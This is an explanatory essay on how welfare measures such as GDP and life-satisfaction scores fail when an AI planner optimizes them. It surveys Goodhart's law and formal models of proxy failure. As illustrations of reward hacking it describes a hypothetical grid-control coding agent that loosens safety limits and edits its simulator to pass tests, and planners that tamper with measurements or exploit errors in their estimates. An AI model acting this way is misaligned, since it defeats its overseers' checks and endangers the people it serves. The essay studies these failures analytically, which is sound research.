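# Measures of social welfare as objectives for AI systems, and how they fail under optimization

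## Welfare, its measures and Goodhart's law

Measures of social welfare are statistics that governments and researchers use to judge how well people's lives are going. The best known is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a given period. Others come from surveys of life satisfaction, indices that combine health, schooling and income, and records of what people choose and pay for. Each tracks welfare only in part. Each is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the thing they care about. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, groups GDP with test scores as a proxy for education and step counts as a proxy for health.

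A proxy can be good enough for monitoring a country and still be a bad target for an AI system. Once developers train or instruct an AI system to raise a quantity, that quantity is the system's *objective*. A *planner* is an AI system that sets or recommends public policy in order to raise an objective. Even without ill will, a planner can do damage if it finds an easier way to raise the number than improving people's lives.

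### Three accounts of wellbeing

Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean what is ultimately good for a person, not what is only useful for getting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* sorts theories of wellbeing into three families.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain. Jeremy Bentham, the classic hedonist, valued an experience by its intensity and duration. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that gives its user any experiences she likes, such as writing a great novel, though none of it really happens. A hedonist has to accept that a life in the machine could be better than a life outside it, which most people are unwilling to accept.

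Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when the person actually gets what she wants. Economists came to this view partly because they can observe choices, whereas pleasure is private and hard to compare. Derek Parfit's counterexample is a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but produces a strong craving every morning. An addict satisfies more desires than other people do, but seems no better off. Some desire theorists therefore count only desires about one's life as a whole, or only those a fully informed person would have.

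According to objective list theories, some things, usually including friendship, knowledge and health, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. But someone has to choose what goes on the list, and critics call the approach elitist because it can count a person as better off for having things she doesn't care about.

The measures divide along the same lines, though not perfectly. Dolan, Layard and Metcalfe (2011), in *Measuring Subjective Well-being for Public Policy*, a report for Britain's Office for National Statistics, tie GDP to desires, since more income lets people satisfy more of their preferences. Measures based on people's choices are tied to desires more directly. A *revealed preference* is one that an observer infers from what someone chooses or pays for, and cost-benefit analysis values benefits by people's willingness to pay. Indices of health and schooling,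 and dashboards such as the United Nations' 2026 dashboard, belong with objective lists. Many of them draw on the economist Amartya Sen's idea of a *capability*, which is what a person is actually able to do and be.

Life satisfaction is hard to classify. Dolan and colleagues treat it as a mental state, in the tradition of Bentham, but grant that reports of moment-to-moment feelings are closer to what Bentham meant. The Happier Lives Institute, which researches ways to raise global wellbeing, suggests in *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) that a satisfaction score might instead add up a person's desires about her life as a whole. The difference between the two readings shows up in data, where high income, for instance, raises life satisfaction more than momentary happiness.

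The choice of account may matter little in ordinary cases, since someone who is happy, successful, wise and loved does well on every plausible theory, as the Happier Lives Institute points out. But Dolan and colleagues cite an analysis of the British Household Panel Survey that applied all three accounts to the same individuals. The results differed dramatically for parents, long-distance commuters and graduates, and between men and women. A system searching hard for easy gains on one measure will not necessarily stay among the cases where the accounts agree.

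Measuring social welfare also requires deciding whose welfare counts (foreigners, future generations, animals) and how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Here we assume these questions are settled. Neth makes a similar assumption about comparisons between people, and notes that the problem with proxies arises even if there is a correct way to make the tradeoffs.

### Giving a measure to an AI system

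Someone who wants an AI system to raise a measure can put it in one of three places.

Developers can use a welfare measure as the reward in reinforcement learning, where they let a system act many times, score each attempt, and adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. National statistics are published far too slowly for this, so developers would probably have to score the system against a simulated economy or a second model that predicts the statistic. The system would then learn to raise an estimate of the statistic, which is itself only a proxy for welfare, and it could earn reward from errors in the estimate as well as from real improvements.

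The measure can also be a target in an instruction. For example, an official might give an already trained system some control over budgets or rules and tell it to raise average life satisfaction in a region over five years. A system that treats the number as a rough sign of what the official wants will behave quite differently from one that treats raising the number as the whole job.

Ranking policies by a welfare score is the use closest to existing practice. Dolan and colleagues describe using survey data to compare very different policy areas and find which spending buys the largest gain in subjective wellbeing. An AI system could draft and score ten thousand options where an analyst would handle ten. Officials would still make the choice, but they would choose from the top of a very long list ranked by the measure.

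What varies across these arrangements is *optimization pressure*: how widely and effectively a system searches for ways to raise its objective. GDP has mostly lived under mild pressure. Governments monitor it closely and look into sudden drops, Dolan and colleagues observe, but do not use it directly to inform policy. Its record in that role is weak evidence about how it would behave as an objective. (Whether real AI systems are maximizers in the strict sense is controversial, as Neth acknowledges, but a system can apply a lot of pressure without being a perfect one.)

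### What governments do with AI now

As of mid-November 2026, the reported uses are more modest than this. According to The Irish Times' *AI should be catalyst to rethink how Government operates, Ministers told* (2026), a paper by Ireland's Department of Public Expenditure for a new Cabinet subcommittee on AI describes adoption across the public service as uneven and mainly for drafting, summarising and processing documents. The proposals aim for faster decisions and shorter waiting times, which are also proxies, but for the quality of a service rather than social welfare. In August, Hosford (2026) reported in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* that Irish civil servants may use certain AI tools but may not use them to generate answers to questions from TDs (members of the Irish parliament).

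Japan allows more. Its Digital Agency runs Gennai, a generative AI platform open to about 180,000 civil servants, and has added an agent that can turn a meeting recording into translated minutes without a further prompt, according to UA.News' *Japan adds AI agent to platform for 180,000 civil servants*. The agency is also testing an application that drafts answers to parliamentary questions and predicts follow-up questions, with one mode for explaining policy and another for taking political considerations into account. Officials still make the policy decisions and give final approval, according to UA.News' *Japan tests AI app for officials' parliamentary responses*, which cites The Japan Times.

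None of these reported uses involves giving a system a national welfare measure to maximize. The reports cover only two countries, so a ministry elsewhere may have tried it. There is interest in bringing such tools closer to the decisions themselves, and *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) argues for using them in policymaking.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The standard warning about turning measures into targets comes from monetary policy. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, presented a paper on British monetary management at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia credits that paper with the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

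*Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account by Goodhart reposted by a blog on central banking, gives the background. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation and needed a more manageable target. Each tended to pick the measure of the money supply that had, until then, had the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust could explain some of this, but the breakdowns looked most extreme in the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. This matters for choosing a welfare measure because a strong past correlation is the usual argument for choosing one, as it was for those monetary targets.

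"Law" is too strong a word for Goodhart's remark, which he describes as a humorous, throwaway line with only limited empirical observation behind it. The popular version, which he credits to Marilyn Strathern, states as a rule what he claimed only as a tendency: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) remark in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that the American social scientist Donald Campbell arrived at a related idea, arguably earlier. Under Campbell's law, the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the social processes it is meant to monitor. Both happened in American police departments under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solve. Some failed to record complaints, or put off recording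 them until they had solved the case. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, very likely including some he had not committed.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

In a *Goodhart effect*, the link between a proxy and welfare weakens or reverses once someone optimizes the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, with both AI and public policy in mind. They write $G$ for the true goal (here, welfare) and $M$ for the proxy. A regulator who cannot observe $G$ accepts only states of the world in which $M$ is at least some threshold $c$, and raising $c$ makes the selection stricter.

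**Regressional.** Let the proxy be welfare plus random error, $M = G + \text{noise}$. Selecting for a high $M$ then selects for high welfare and for lucky errors at once. If both parts follow a normal distribution and the errors average zero, the expected welfare behind a score $m$ is

$$E[G \mid M=m] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma^2}\,(m-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is average welfare, $\sigma_G^2$ the variance of welfare and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. Suppose a planner tries out 200 local programmes whose true effects on life satisfaction average zero, and the survey noise varies as much as the true effects do. The fraction is then one half. A programme that shows a gain of 0.6 points has an expected true gain of 0.3.

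With any inexact measure, the option that scores highest will tend to turn out worse than its score. It may still be the right choice. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, records Garrabrant's observation that in the simple case of normal distributions, the highest scorer is still the best pick. The problem is more serious when the estimates for some options are much noisier than for others. Arbital's example has five actions worth 10 each, which the agent estimates with a standard deviation of 2, and five actions worth minus 20, which it estimates with a standard deviation of 100. By a rough calculation, an agent that takes the action with the highest estimate will choose one of the harmful five about nine times in ten. A planner that ranks thousands of policies will therefore tend to put the ones it estimates least precisely at the top of its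 list.

**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when a proxy was accurate over the observed range, but selection pushes the world out of that range. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two causes. The fitted relationship may have been too simple all along (a straight line fitted to the start of a curve), or the relationship may change past some boundary. For example, suppose a planner uses GDP as its proxy in a country where people work between 30 and 45 hours a week. Within that range, longer hours might go with better lives because they bring in money that people need. If the planner raises GDP by moving everyone to 75 hours, it is outside the range of the data, and the old correlation can't predict how exhaustion will affect families.

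In the **causal** case, the proxy is correlated with welfare but does not cause it, so intervening on the proxy may not change welfare. Years of schooling correlate with knowledge, so a capability index might include them. A planner can raise this figure by keeping teenagers enrolled until they are twenty without hiring more teachers, which adds years of schooling but no knowledge. Unlike in the extremal case, the proxy does not have to reach extreme values for this to happen. Even the first added year may be worthless, because the planner produced it in a different way from the years in the historical data.

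In the **adversarial** form of Goodhart's law, people with goals of their own respond to the measure. Suppose a planner treats purchases as revealed preferences and directs support towards whatever people buy most. Companies that work this out will make subscriptions easy to start and hard to cancel, and the planner will record strong demand. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish agents who exploit a measure for ends they already had from agents whose goals the planner has altered with an incentive. They name the second pattern after a story, possibly apocryphal, about a bounty on cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. Training an AI system on a welfare measure looks a lot like the cobra case, because the planner gives the system a goal that matches the measure, and the system may then find a way to raise the measure that the planner never considered.

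### Three questions for any candidate

These mechanisms often occur together, and a person choosing an objective will seldom know in advance which one will make it fail. It is more practical to ask what a planner could do to raise each candidate measure.

1. Which unmeasured goods would a planner sacrifice? An *unmeasured good* is something that matters for welfare but does not enter the proxy. Money and time are limited, so taking them from whatever the number omits is often the cheapest way to raise it. Neth's example is a university department that maximizes its publication count and ends up flooding journals with variations of the same paper; he also works out formal conditions under which such tradeoffs do harm.

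2. How could a planner change the people it measures? A satisfaction score goes up when lives improve, and it can also go up when people expect less. The Happier Lives Institute reports an objection called automaximisation: if only self-chosen desires matter, people can make their lives go as well as possible by wanting only what is trivially easy to get, such as having hair. What people could do to themselves, a planner with influence over schools and media might do for them. Parfit's drug is the same worry for measures that count choices.

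3. How could someone tamper with the measurement? *Measurement tampering* is raising the recorded value of a proxy by interfering with the data, the instrument or the people who report. Coaching survey respondents to answer "nine" belongs here, because their lives and their wishes stay as they were. The tampering need not start with the AI system. Goodhart noticed that authorities who have set a target often want to show that they met it, and may hold back when they see others manipulating the result. The officials best placed to catch a planner faking its numbers could be the ones who most want the numbers to be true.

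## When maximizing a measure lowers welfare

A planner that takes resources away from the goods its objective omits may still leave people better off overall if those goods matter little or cannot fall much further. Several papers try to identify when it leaves them worse off. The best-known model deals with a proxy that omits some goods. Later work deals with random error in a proxy and with how much information a safe objective would need.

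### What happens to omitted goods

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, imagine a person who can change the world only by directing a powerful AI system, and who cannot write down everything she cares about. They build the model from five pieces:

1. A state of the world is a list of numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, one for each good that matters. For a small town the goods might be income, free time, clean air and trust between neighbours.
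2. Resources are scarce. A cost function $C$ rises with every good, and only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are feasible.
3. Each good has a lower bound $b_i$, the worst level it can reach.
4. True utility, $U(s)$, rises with every good. This is welfare.
5. The proxy, $\tilde U$, rises with every good it includes, but it includes only $J$ of the $L$ goods.

The AI system then moves the world through feasible states until the proxy is as high as possible. The model places almost no restriction on the sequence of states.

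Suppose the town's proxy covers income and free time, and the planner has settled on a state that maximizes it. If the air were still cleaner than its lower bound, the planner could let it get slightly worse and spend the freed resources on income. The new state would be feasible and would have a higher proxy, because air quality does not enter the proxy. The old state would then not have been the maximum, so the air must already be at its lower bound. The same argument applies to trust and every other omitted good in any version of the model, so all of them are at their lower bounds once the process settles, even if the planner has nothing against them.

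Economists studied the same problem in people long before this. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) traces it to principal-agent models, in which an employer designs incentives for someone whose actions she cannot fully observe. The paper cites Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 paper on agents with several tasks. A worker who earns a bonus for the one task the employer can measure will tend to neglect the others.

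Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that driving omitted goods to their lower bounds need not lower welfare, so they add a condition to prove harm. For every welfare level $u$, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have welfare of at least $u$ must be compact. (Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leaves the set, either because resources run out or because welfare drops below $u$.) Under this condition, maximizing any incomplete proxy ends with welfare at or below any given level, however low, provided that at least one omitted good can fall far enough. Without compactness, the guarantee fails for some incomplete proxy.

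The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy value among those with welfare of at least $u$, which exists because the set of such states is compact. Lowering an omitted good slightly further frees resources to increase a measured one, which raises the proxy above its value at any state with welfare of at least $u$. A planner that maximizes the proxy must therefore end up with welfare below $u$. Only the omitted good's lower bound could block this trade, so the theorem requires that bound to be low.

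Compactness follows from diminishing returns, along with some technical assumptions. Returns diminish in the required way if each extra unit of resources spent on a good adds less welfare than the one before, and the gain shrinks towards zero as the good becomes abundant, as is true of most things people value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Welfare is the sum of four goods (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community wellbeing), whose squares cannot add up to more than 100. When the system optimizes a proxy made of revenue and engagement quality, welfare rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same happens when the proxy is any other pair of goods. Welfare can reach at most 20, with each good at 5. If no good can fall below zero, a system that maximizes the sum of two goods sets each of them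 at about 7.1 and the others at zero, which gives a welfare of about 14.1.

### An example with two goods

Neth gives an example small enough to check by hand. Only two goods matter, $x$ and $y$ (happiness and beauty, say), and welfare is $x + y$. The proxy is $x$ alone. Neither good can go below zero, and resources limit them by

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20.$$

The best feasible state splits the resources equally. Then $2^x = 2^y = 10$, each good is at about 3.32, and welfare is about 6.64. A planner that maximizes $x$ sets $y$ to zero. That leaves $2^x = 19$, so $x$ and welfare are both about 4.25.

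Suppose the town starts at (3, 3), with welfare of 6, and the planner uses up the spare resources before it takes any from $y$:

| $x$ (the proxy) | $y$ (omitted) | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The proxy improves at every step, but welfare improves only while there are spare resources. By the time $x$ reaches 4, welfare has lost everything it gained. The last 0.25 increase in $x$ reduces $y$ by 2.

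Suppose the planner instead starts at (2, 2), where welfare is 4. It ends in the same corner, where welfare is 4.25, so this time people end up slightly better off than before. But on the way it passes through (4, 2), where welfare is 6, so they would have been much better off if it had stopped there.

Neth defines two measures of the damage. *Ideal proxy loss* is the best feasible welfare minus the welfare at the proxy's maximum, which here is about 2.4 from either starting point. *Actual proxy loss* is the welfare of the status quo minus the welfare at the proxy's maximum. It is 1.75 from (3, 3) and about −0.25, a slight gain, from (2, 2). Finding and maximizing the true welfare function instead of the proxy is worthwhile if doing so uses up less than the ideal loss of 2.4 points of welfare.

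### When the loss is real

Neth's first objection to compactness as an account of when proxies fail is that it does not guarantee a loss. The two-good example satisfies the condition, but a planner that starts from (2, 2) still leaves people better off, because $y$ hits its lower bound before much damage is done. The theorem shows that maximization *would be* terrible if some omitted good could fall far enough, but whether it can fall that far is a separate, factual question. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) made much the same point, summarizing the result as roughly that an optimal agent does arbitrarily badly if an arbitrarily bad region exists.

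Second, the condition excludes reasonable views of welfare. If there is a limit to how bad things can get, then for a low enough $u$ every state has welfare of at least $u$. The set then contains everything the resource constraint allows, which has no lower limit once the lower bounds are ignored, so it isn't compact. Neth illustrates this by squashing $x + y$ into the range between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped function. The ranking of states stays the same and the planner still ends in the bad corner, but compactness fails, so the condition doesn't track the harm.

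His two replacements are easier to apply.

**Minimal Balance** requires that in every feasible state with the highest possible welfare, some good that the proxy omits is above its lower bound. Maximizing the proxy takes all omitted goods to their lower bounds, so under this condition the planner falls short of the highest possible welfare, though this does not imply that anyone ends up worse off than today.

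**Actual Balance** requires that some omitted good is above its lower bound today, and that every feasible state with this good at its lower bound is worse than today. When it holds, maximizing the proxy eventually makes things worse than they are now. In the example, the condition holds at (3, 3), because no state with $y = 0$ has welfare above 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2).

Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, which can be incomplete, so it is useful when people disagree about how to put welfare on a numerical scale. To apply it, someone judging an objective can pick one good that the measure omits, such as freedom from arbitrary arrest, imagine it as bad as the planner could make it, and ask whether any feasible amount of the measured goods could make up for that. If not, that one good is enough to make the measure unsafe to maximize without limit, under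 the model's assumptions.

The condition is harder to meet where life is already bad. A government facing a famine might raise the food supply at the expense of almost everything else and still leave people better off. Neth defends Actual Balance partly by arguing that the world is somewhat well-rounded and that there is some reason for the way things are. This argument is more convincing for a stable, prosperous country than for one at war.

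### What the model leaves out

All of these results concern the end of the process. Neth notes that nothing can be said about speed without further assumptions about the path, so the fall from 6 to 4.25 could take a year or a century. A theorem about the limit therefore does not establish whether a measure can be used safely for five years. In the position paper *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers cannot locate the breaking point in advance because they do not know exactly how the objective differs from what they want. They also think severe failure is plausibly the default under strong optimization, but this claim is more speculative because it depends on which kinds of difference are common in practice.

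The model also assumes that the planner has enough control to reach the proxy's maximum. In practice, courts, elections and other events can stop an omitted good from falling to its lower bound. Neth grants this but thinks it unwise to rely on outside interference always working in our favour.

The model also leaves out people's responses to the planner. No companies game the measure and no officials manipulate the figures, and Neth lists strategic behaviour among the things a better model would include. Strategic behaviour could make the outcome worse through the adversarial effects that Manheim and Garrabrant describe. It could also help, since residents who notice that their air is getting dirtier can vote, sue or move away.

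The assumption most likely to fail in ordinary policy is that increasing any good always uses up resources. Better health lets people work more, and trust makes business cheaper. If an omitted good helps produce resources in this way, letting it decline frees nothing, and the argument that optimization will push it to its lower bound fails. A planner that maximizes output would then look after workers' health until further improvement no longer raised output, but it would have no such reason to look after retired people.

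A planner that maximizes the measure therefore has to preserve an omitted good if the measure depends on it, but not if the two have moved together only because the country grew richer. Neth shows that the first theorem even covers a proxy with no value of its own. Suppose welfare is $x$ and the proxy $y$ was chosen because the two have always moved together. A planner that maximizes $y$ still takes $x$ to its lower bound, provided the two compete for resources.

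NeurIPS's published meta-review records doubts about how far the results apply to current real-world settings. One good reason for such doubts is that goods depend on one another, though this protects an omitted good only if the measured goods depend on it.

### Random error in the measure

A proxy can also cover everything that matters and still be inaccurate, as in regressional Goodhart. The measured effect of a policy option is then its true welfare effect plus an error, $M = G + \xi$. If the two parts are independent and normal with average 0, and welfare has variance 1 and the error variance $\sigma^2$, the earlier formula reduces to

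$$E[G \mid M = m] = \frac{m}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

With an error variance of 4, an option with a measured effect of 10 has an expected true effect of only 2, though the option with the highest measured effect is still the best choice.

(The zero point in this calculation is the average option on the planner's list. If an AI system drafts thousands of policies and most of them are harmful, the average option is worse than doing nothing.)

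The result changes when large errors are more common than they would be under a normal distribution. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any decaying exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study a planner that accepts any option whose measured value is above a threshold $t$, and ask how expected welfare changes as $t$ rises.

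In a simple example, one option has a true effect of 1, another has no effect, and an option passes if its measured effect exceeds 10. If the measurement error is normal with variance 1, the better option is about 15,000 times as likely to pass, so passing is strong evidence of quality. If the chance of an error larger than $x$ instead shrinks only as $1/x^3$, the better option is about 1.4 times as likely to pass. Raising the threshold to 100 lowers that ratio to 1.03, and passing is then almost no evidence of quality.

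Kwa and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the error is independent of welfare and heavy-tailed (in a slightly strengthened sense), and very large welfare effects are sufficiently rarer than very large errors. Then, as the bar for acceptance rises, the expected welfare of the accepted options approaches the average for all options, which is what the planner would expect from picking at random. If the error instead has a light enough tail, and welfare has no upper limit, expected welfare grows without limit.

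If a measure's error is independent of welfare, choosing options that score above a threshold cannot push expected welfare below the average across all options, however heavy the error's tail, because a better option is always at least as likely as a worse one to pass. But moderate selection raises expected welfare, so a planner that keeps raising the threshold can lose what it had gained.

Some measures have heavier-tailed errors than others. The average of answers on a 0 to 10 scale cannot be wrong by more than 10 points, so its error has no heavy tail. Income in a simulated economy has no upper limit, and a bug might credit one odd policy with a thousandfold rise. Kwa and colleagues point out that putting upper and lower limits on a score prevents this kind of failure, but can create another where the real stakes are heavy-tailed. In their example, a stock-trading agent whose reward is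 clipped has no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses. Similarly, a lower limit on a planner's score could cause a bad harvest and a famine to be scored the same.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. When one such model, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by another language model, the scores looked roughly normal. Scores for random strings of text were harder to classify. Light tails and independent error should together rule out overoptimization, but other researchers have observed it in experiments with reward models. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors are not independent of true quality.

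### Error that depends on welfare

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. They sort the outcomes by what happens to the options above the bar as the bar rises:

| Outcome | Correlation between measure and welfare | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Approaches its maximum |
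| Weak | Not specified | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not specified | Falls to its minimum |

(The names can confuse. What Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic, a return to the average, is only "weak" on this scale.)

In the benign case, where maximizing the measure raises welfare, the two can still be almost uncorrelated among the top-scoring options. When welfare and error are independent and both normal with variance 1, the correlation between measure and welfare among options that score above $m$ is about $1.4/m$ for large $m$. At a threshold of 10 it is only about 0.14, although expected welfare continues to rise with the threshold. An analyst who looks only at the winning policies and finds little correlation between their scores and how well they worked has therefore not shown that the measure failed.

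For jointly normal welfare and error, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that expected welfare above a high bar is approximately

$$E[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\, m,$$

where $a$ is the variance of welfare, $b$ the variance of the error and $c$ their covariance. They assume that $a$ is larger than $b$, which makes the fraction positive. Since $a + c$ is also the covariance between welfare and the measure, the fraction can turn negative only if the measure was negatively correlated with welfare from the start, and nobody would choose such a measure. In this tidy case, a proxy with a positive correlation remains worth raising at any level of pressure.

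Under other forms of dependence between welfare and the measure's error, optimization can stop raising welfare even when the tails are light. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, welfare is normal with variance 1. The measure is exact for options with welfare above 1 or below minus 1, and has normal error with variance 4 for the middling options in between. As the required score rises, almost every option that meets it is a middling one with a large positive error, because options with welfare that high are much rarer. Expected welfare therefore approaches a limit. Kwa and colleagues put this limit at 0, which seems to be a slip. It should be 1, because the best of the middling options are by far the most likely to reach a high score. With either limit, a planner that keeps demanding higher scores eventually stops getting better policies.

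To get a full reversal, Majka and El-Mhamdi use an error that tends to be larger where welfare is lower. This could happen if officials in some districts punished anyone who complained. The worse a district was, the more its reported satisfaction would exceed the truth, and a planner searching for the highest reports would choose the districts where people were most afraid. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, welfare averages 1 and cannot go below 0, and the error is heavy-tailed. With one choice of settings, expected welfare among options that measure above 20 is about 0.0025, and it approaches zero, the worst possible value, as that threshold rises.

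Their example also shows that heavier tails are not always worse. When they made the tail of the error lighter but kept this kind of dependence, welfare fell towards zero faster. So to judge a welfare measure, one has to know both how large its errors are overall and whether they are concentrated among the people who are doing badly.

### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund and colleagues argue that for a sufficiently capable system, fixing the objective by adding the omitted goods and correcting the known errors would take an impossible amount of information.

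Their result concerns objectives that score only outcomes and ignore how they came about, as every national welfare measure does. They define catastrophe by comparing two values. The *contemporary value*, $V_0$, is the best expected result of a policy chosen with no knowledge of the world or of what people want. The *primordial value*, $\overline V$, is the best expected result when an agent that understands the world perfectly maximizes an objective unrelated to what people want.

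Marklund and colleagues expect a superintelligent robot with a random goal to produce a far worse result than a robot with an untrained neural network. The untrained robot falls over and lies there, while the superintelligent one might rearrange the world to suit its goal. They count a result as catastrophic if its value falls below some threshold $V^\dagger$ between the values of these two results, so on this picture the danger comes from competence.

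Let $r^*$ be what people want and $\hat r$ the objective that the system receives. The theorem puts a lower limit on the information that $\hat r$ must carry about $r^*$ if the expected result is to reach the threshold:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; D\!\left(V^\dagger \,\middle\|\, \overline V + \tfrac{1}{2}\overline\sigma\right).$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two weighted coins, a standard measure of how different two probabilities are. It becomes large when good outcomes are very rare among all possible outcomes. The quantity $\overline\sigma$ is the spread of results around the primordial value. Each outcome has some chance that a capable system could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the ways the world might be, and $p$ is the highest of these chances.

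The factor $1/p$ appears because the designer has to fix the objective without knowing which outcomes are attainable. If the system cannot reach the outcome it ranks highest, it moves to the next one, so that one has to be good too. If each outcome has a one in a million chance of being attainable, the designer needs about a million good outcomes at the top of the ranking.

One example is a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid and is scored on how few power cuts occur and whether its code passes simulation tests. Most cuts are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. To keep passing the tests, it edits the simulator. The designers could rule out both tricks once they had thought of them, but there are too many others to list in advance.

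Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome in full might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might need millions or billions of such descriptions. The bound is much smaller with less extreme inputs. If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5, $\overline V + \overline\sigma/2$ is 0.01 and $p$ is one in a billion, the bound is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. That is far more information than the written definition of any welfare statistic contains, but developers routinely train AI systems on much more data. The theorem shows that the requirement grows as good outcomes become rarer and harder to reach, but it does not establish how rare or hard to reach they are.

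The proof also assumes that a system learns nothing about the value of other outcomes when it learns the value of one. This is a strong assumption, and it doesn't fit people's values, since someone who knows that one famine is terrible knows a good deal about other famines. Marklund and colleagues respond with a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into groups, all the outcomes in a group are equally good, and $p$ becomes the chance of reaching the group. They argue that the bound can stay just as large, but this argument depends on the outcomes in a group being attainable or unattainable together. If a group instead contains 1,000 outcomes, each with an independent one in a thousand chance of being attainable, the chance that at least one is attainable is 63 per cent, and the factor $1/p$ drops from 1,000 to about 1.6. Whether the requirement is prohibitive therefore depends on how well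 a system can generalize from what people tell it, and Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalization to future work.

### Goldilocks' law

In the same paper, Marklund and colleagues prove a more hopeful theorem about a system that balances its objective against a penalty for departing from a safe starting policy. A number $\lambda$ sets the optimization pressure. The system stays close to the starting policy when $\lambda$ is near zero and approaches full maximization as $\lambda$ grows. They prove that however little information the designer can supply, some objective and some positive $\lambda$ give an expected result better than $V_0$. The only assumption is that some of the equally sensible starting policies might turn out better than others. They call this Goldilocks' law because a system does some good with the right amount of capability but causes a catastrophe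 with too much.

Neth's planner behaves the same way. It starts from (2, 2), and welfare rises to 6 before falling to 4.25. If the planner's search had been limited to the right extent, welfare would have risen by half, even though the proxy ignores half of what matters.

But Goldilocks' law establishes only that a suitable objective and a suitable pressure exist. A ministry with a measure in mind cannot tell from the theorem whether that measure is suitable. The theorem also gives no way to find $\lambda$ and no estimate of how much good the system would do.

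Even a policy that stays close to the starting policy can score higher without improving welfare. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the score is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some new policies have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small penalty. Their construction leaves the system's behaviour almost unchanged, but makes outcomes that score above some huge number $t$ happen with probability $c/t$. With $c = 5$ and $t = 1{,}000$, one outcome in 200 scores above 1,000, which raises the average by roughly 5. As $t$ increases, these outcomes become rarer and the penalty shrinks towards zero, but the gain in average score remains. If the heavy tail comes from error in the score and welfare itself is light-tailed, expected welfare ends up no higher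 than under the starting policy.

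## GDP as the objective

Governments still watch GDP more closely than any other number, according to the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP*, so it may well be the first welfare measure that anyone gives to a planner. Its advantages are that it is a single figure with detailed international rules and that it mostly records transactions, so a planner can't raise it just by persuading people to answer a survey differently. But it leaves out several things that compete with it for people's time or for natural resources, which is when the theorems above predict trouble.

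### What GDP counts

GDP adds up spending on final goods and services, which are those that nobody uses up in making something else for sale. It excludes imports, because other countries produced them:

$$\text{GDP} = C + I + G + X - M.$$

Here $C$ is household consumption, $I$ investment, $G$ government consumption, $X$ exports and $M$ imports. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* gives the example of an American shop that buys a Chinese sofa for 500 dollars and sells it for 1,000. US GDP rises by roughly the 500 dollar difference.

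The best-known omission is unpaid work at home. As the OECD's *Including unpaid household activities* explains, the accounts include food that families grow for themselves, the housing that owner-occupiers in effect provide for themselves, and paid domestic work. They exclude cooking, cleaning, repairs, volunteering and looking after one's own children.

If two neighbouring families start looking after each other's children instead of their own, and each pays the other 20,000 dollars a year, GDP rises by 40,000 dollars. The children get the same care as before, and the families have no more to spend, and they have less if they declare the income and owe tax on it. Paid childcare often does make people better off, for instance when it lets a parent take a job she wants, but GDP rises by the amount of the payment whether or not anyone benefits.

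Leisure adds nothing to GDP. An extra 1,000 dollars of output adds the same amount to GDP whether the money goes to a cleaner or a billionaire. Oil counts as output when a company pumps it, with no deduction for the depleted reserves.

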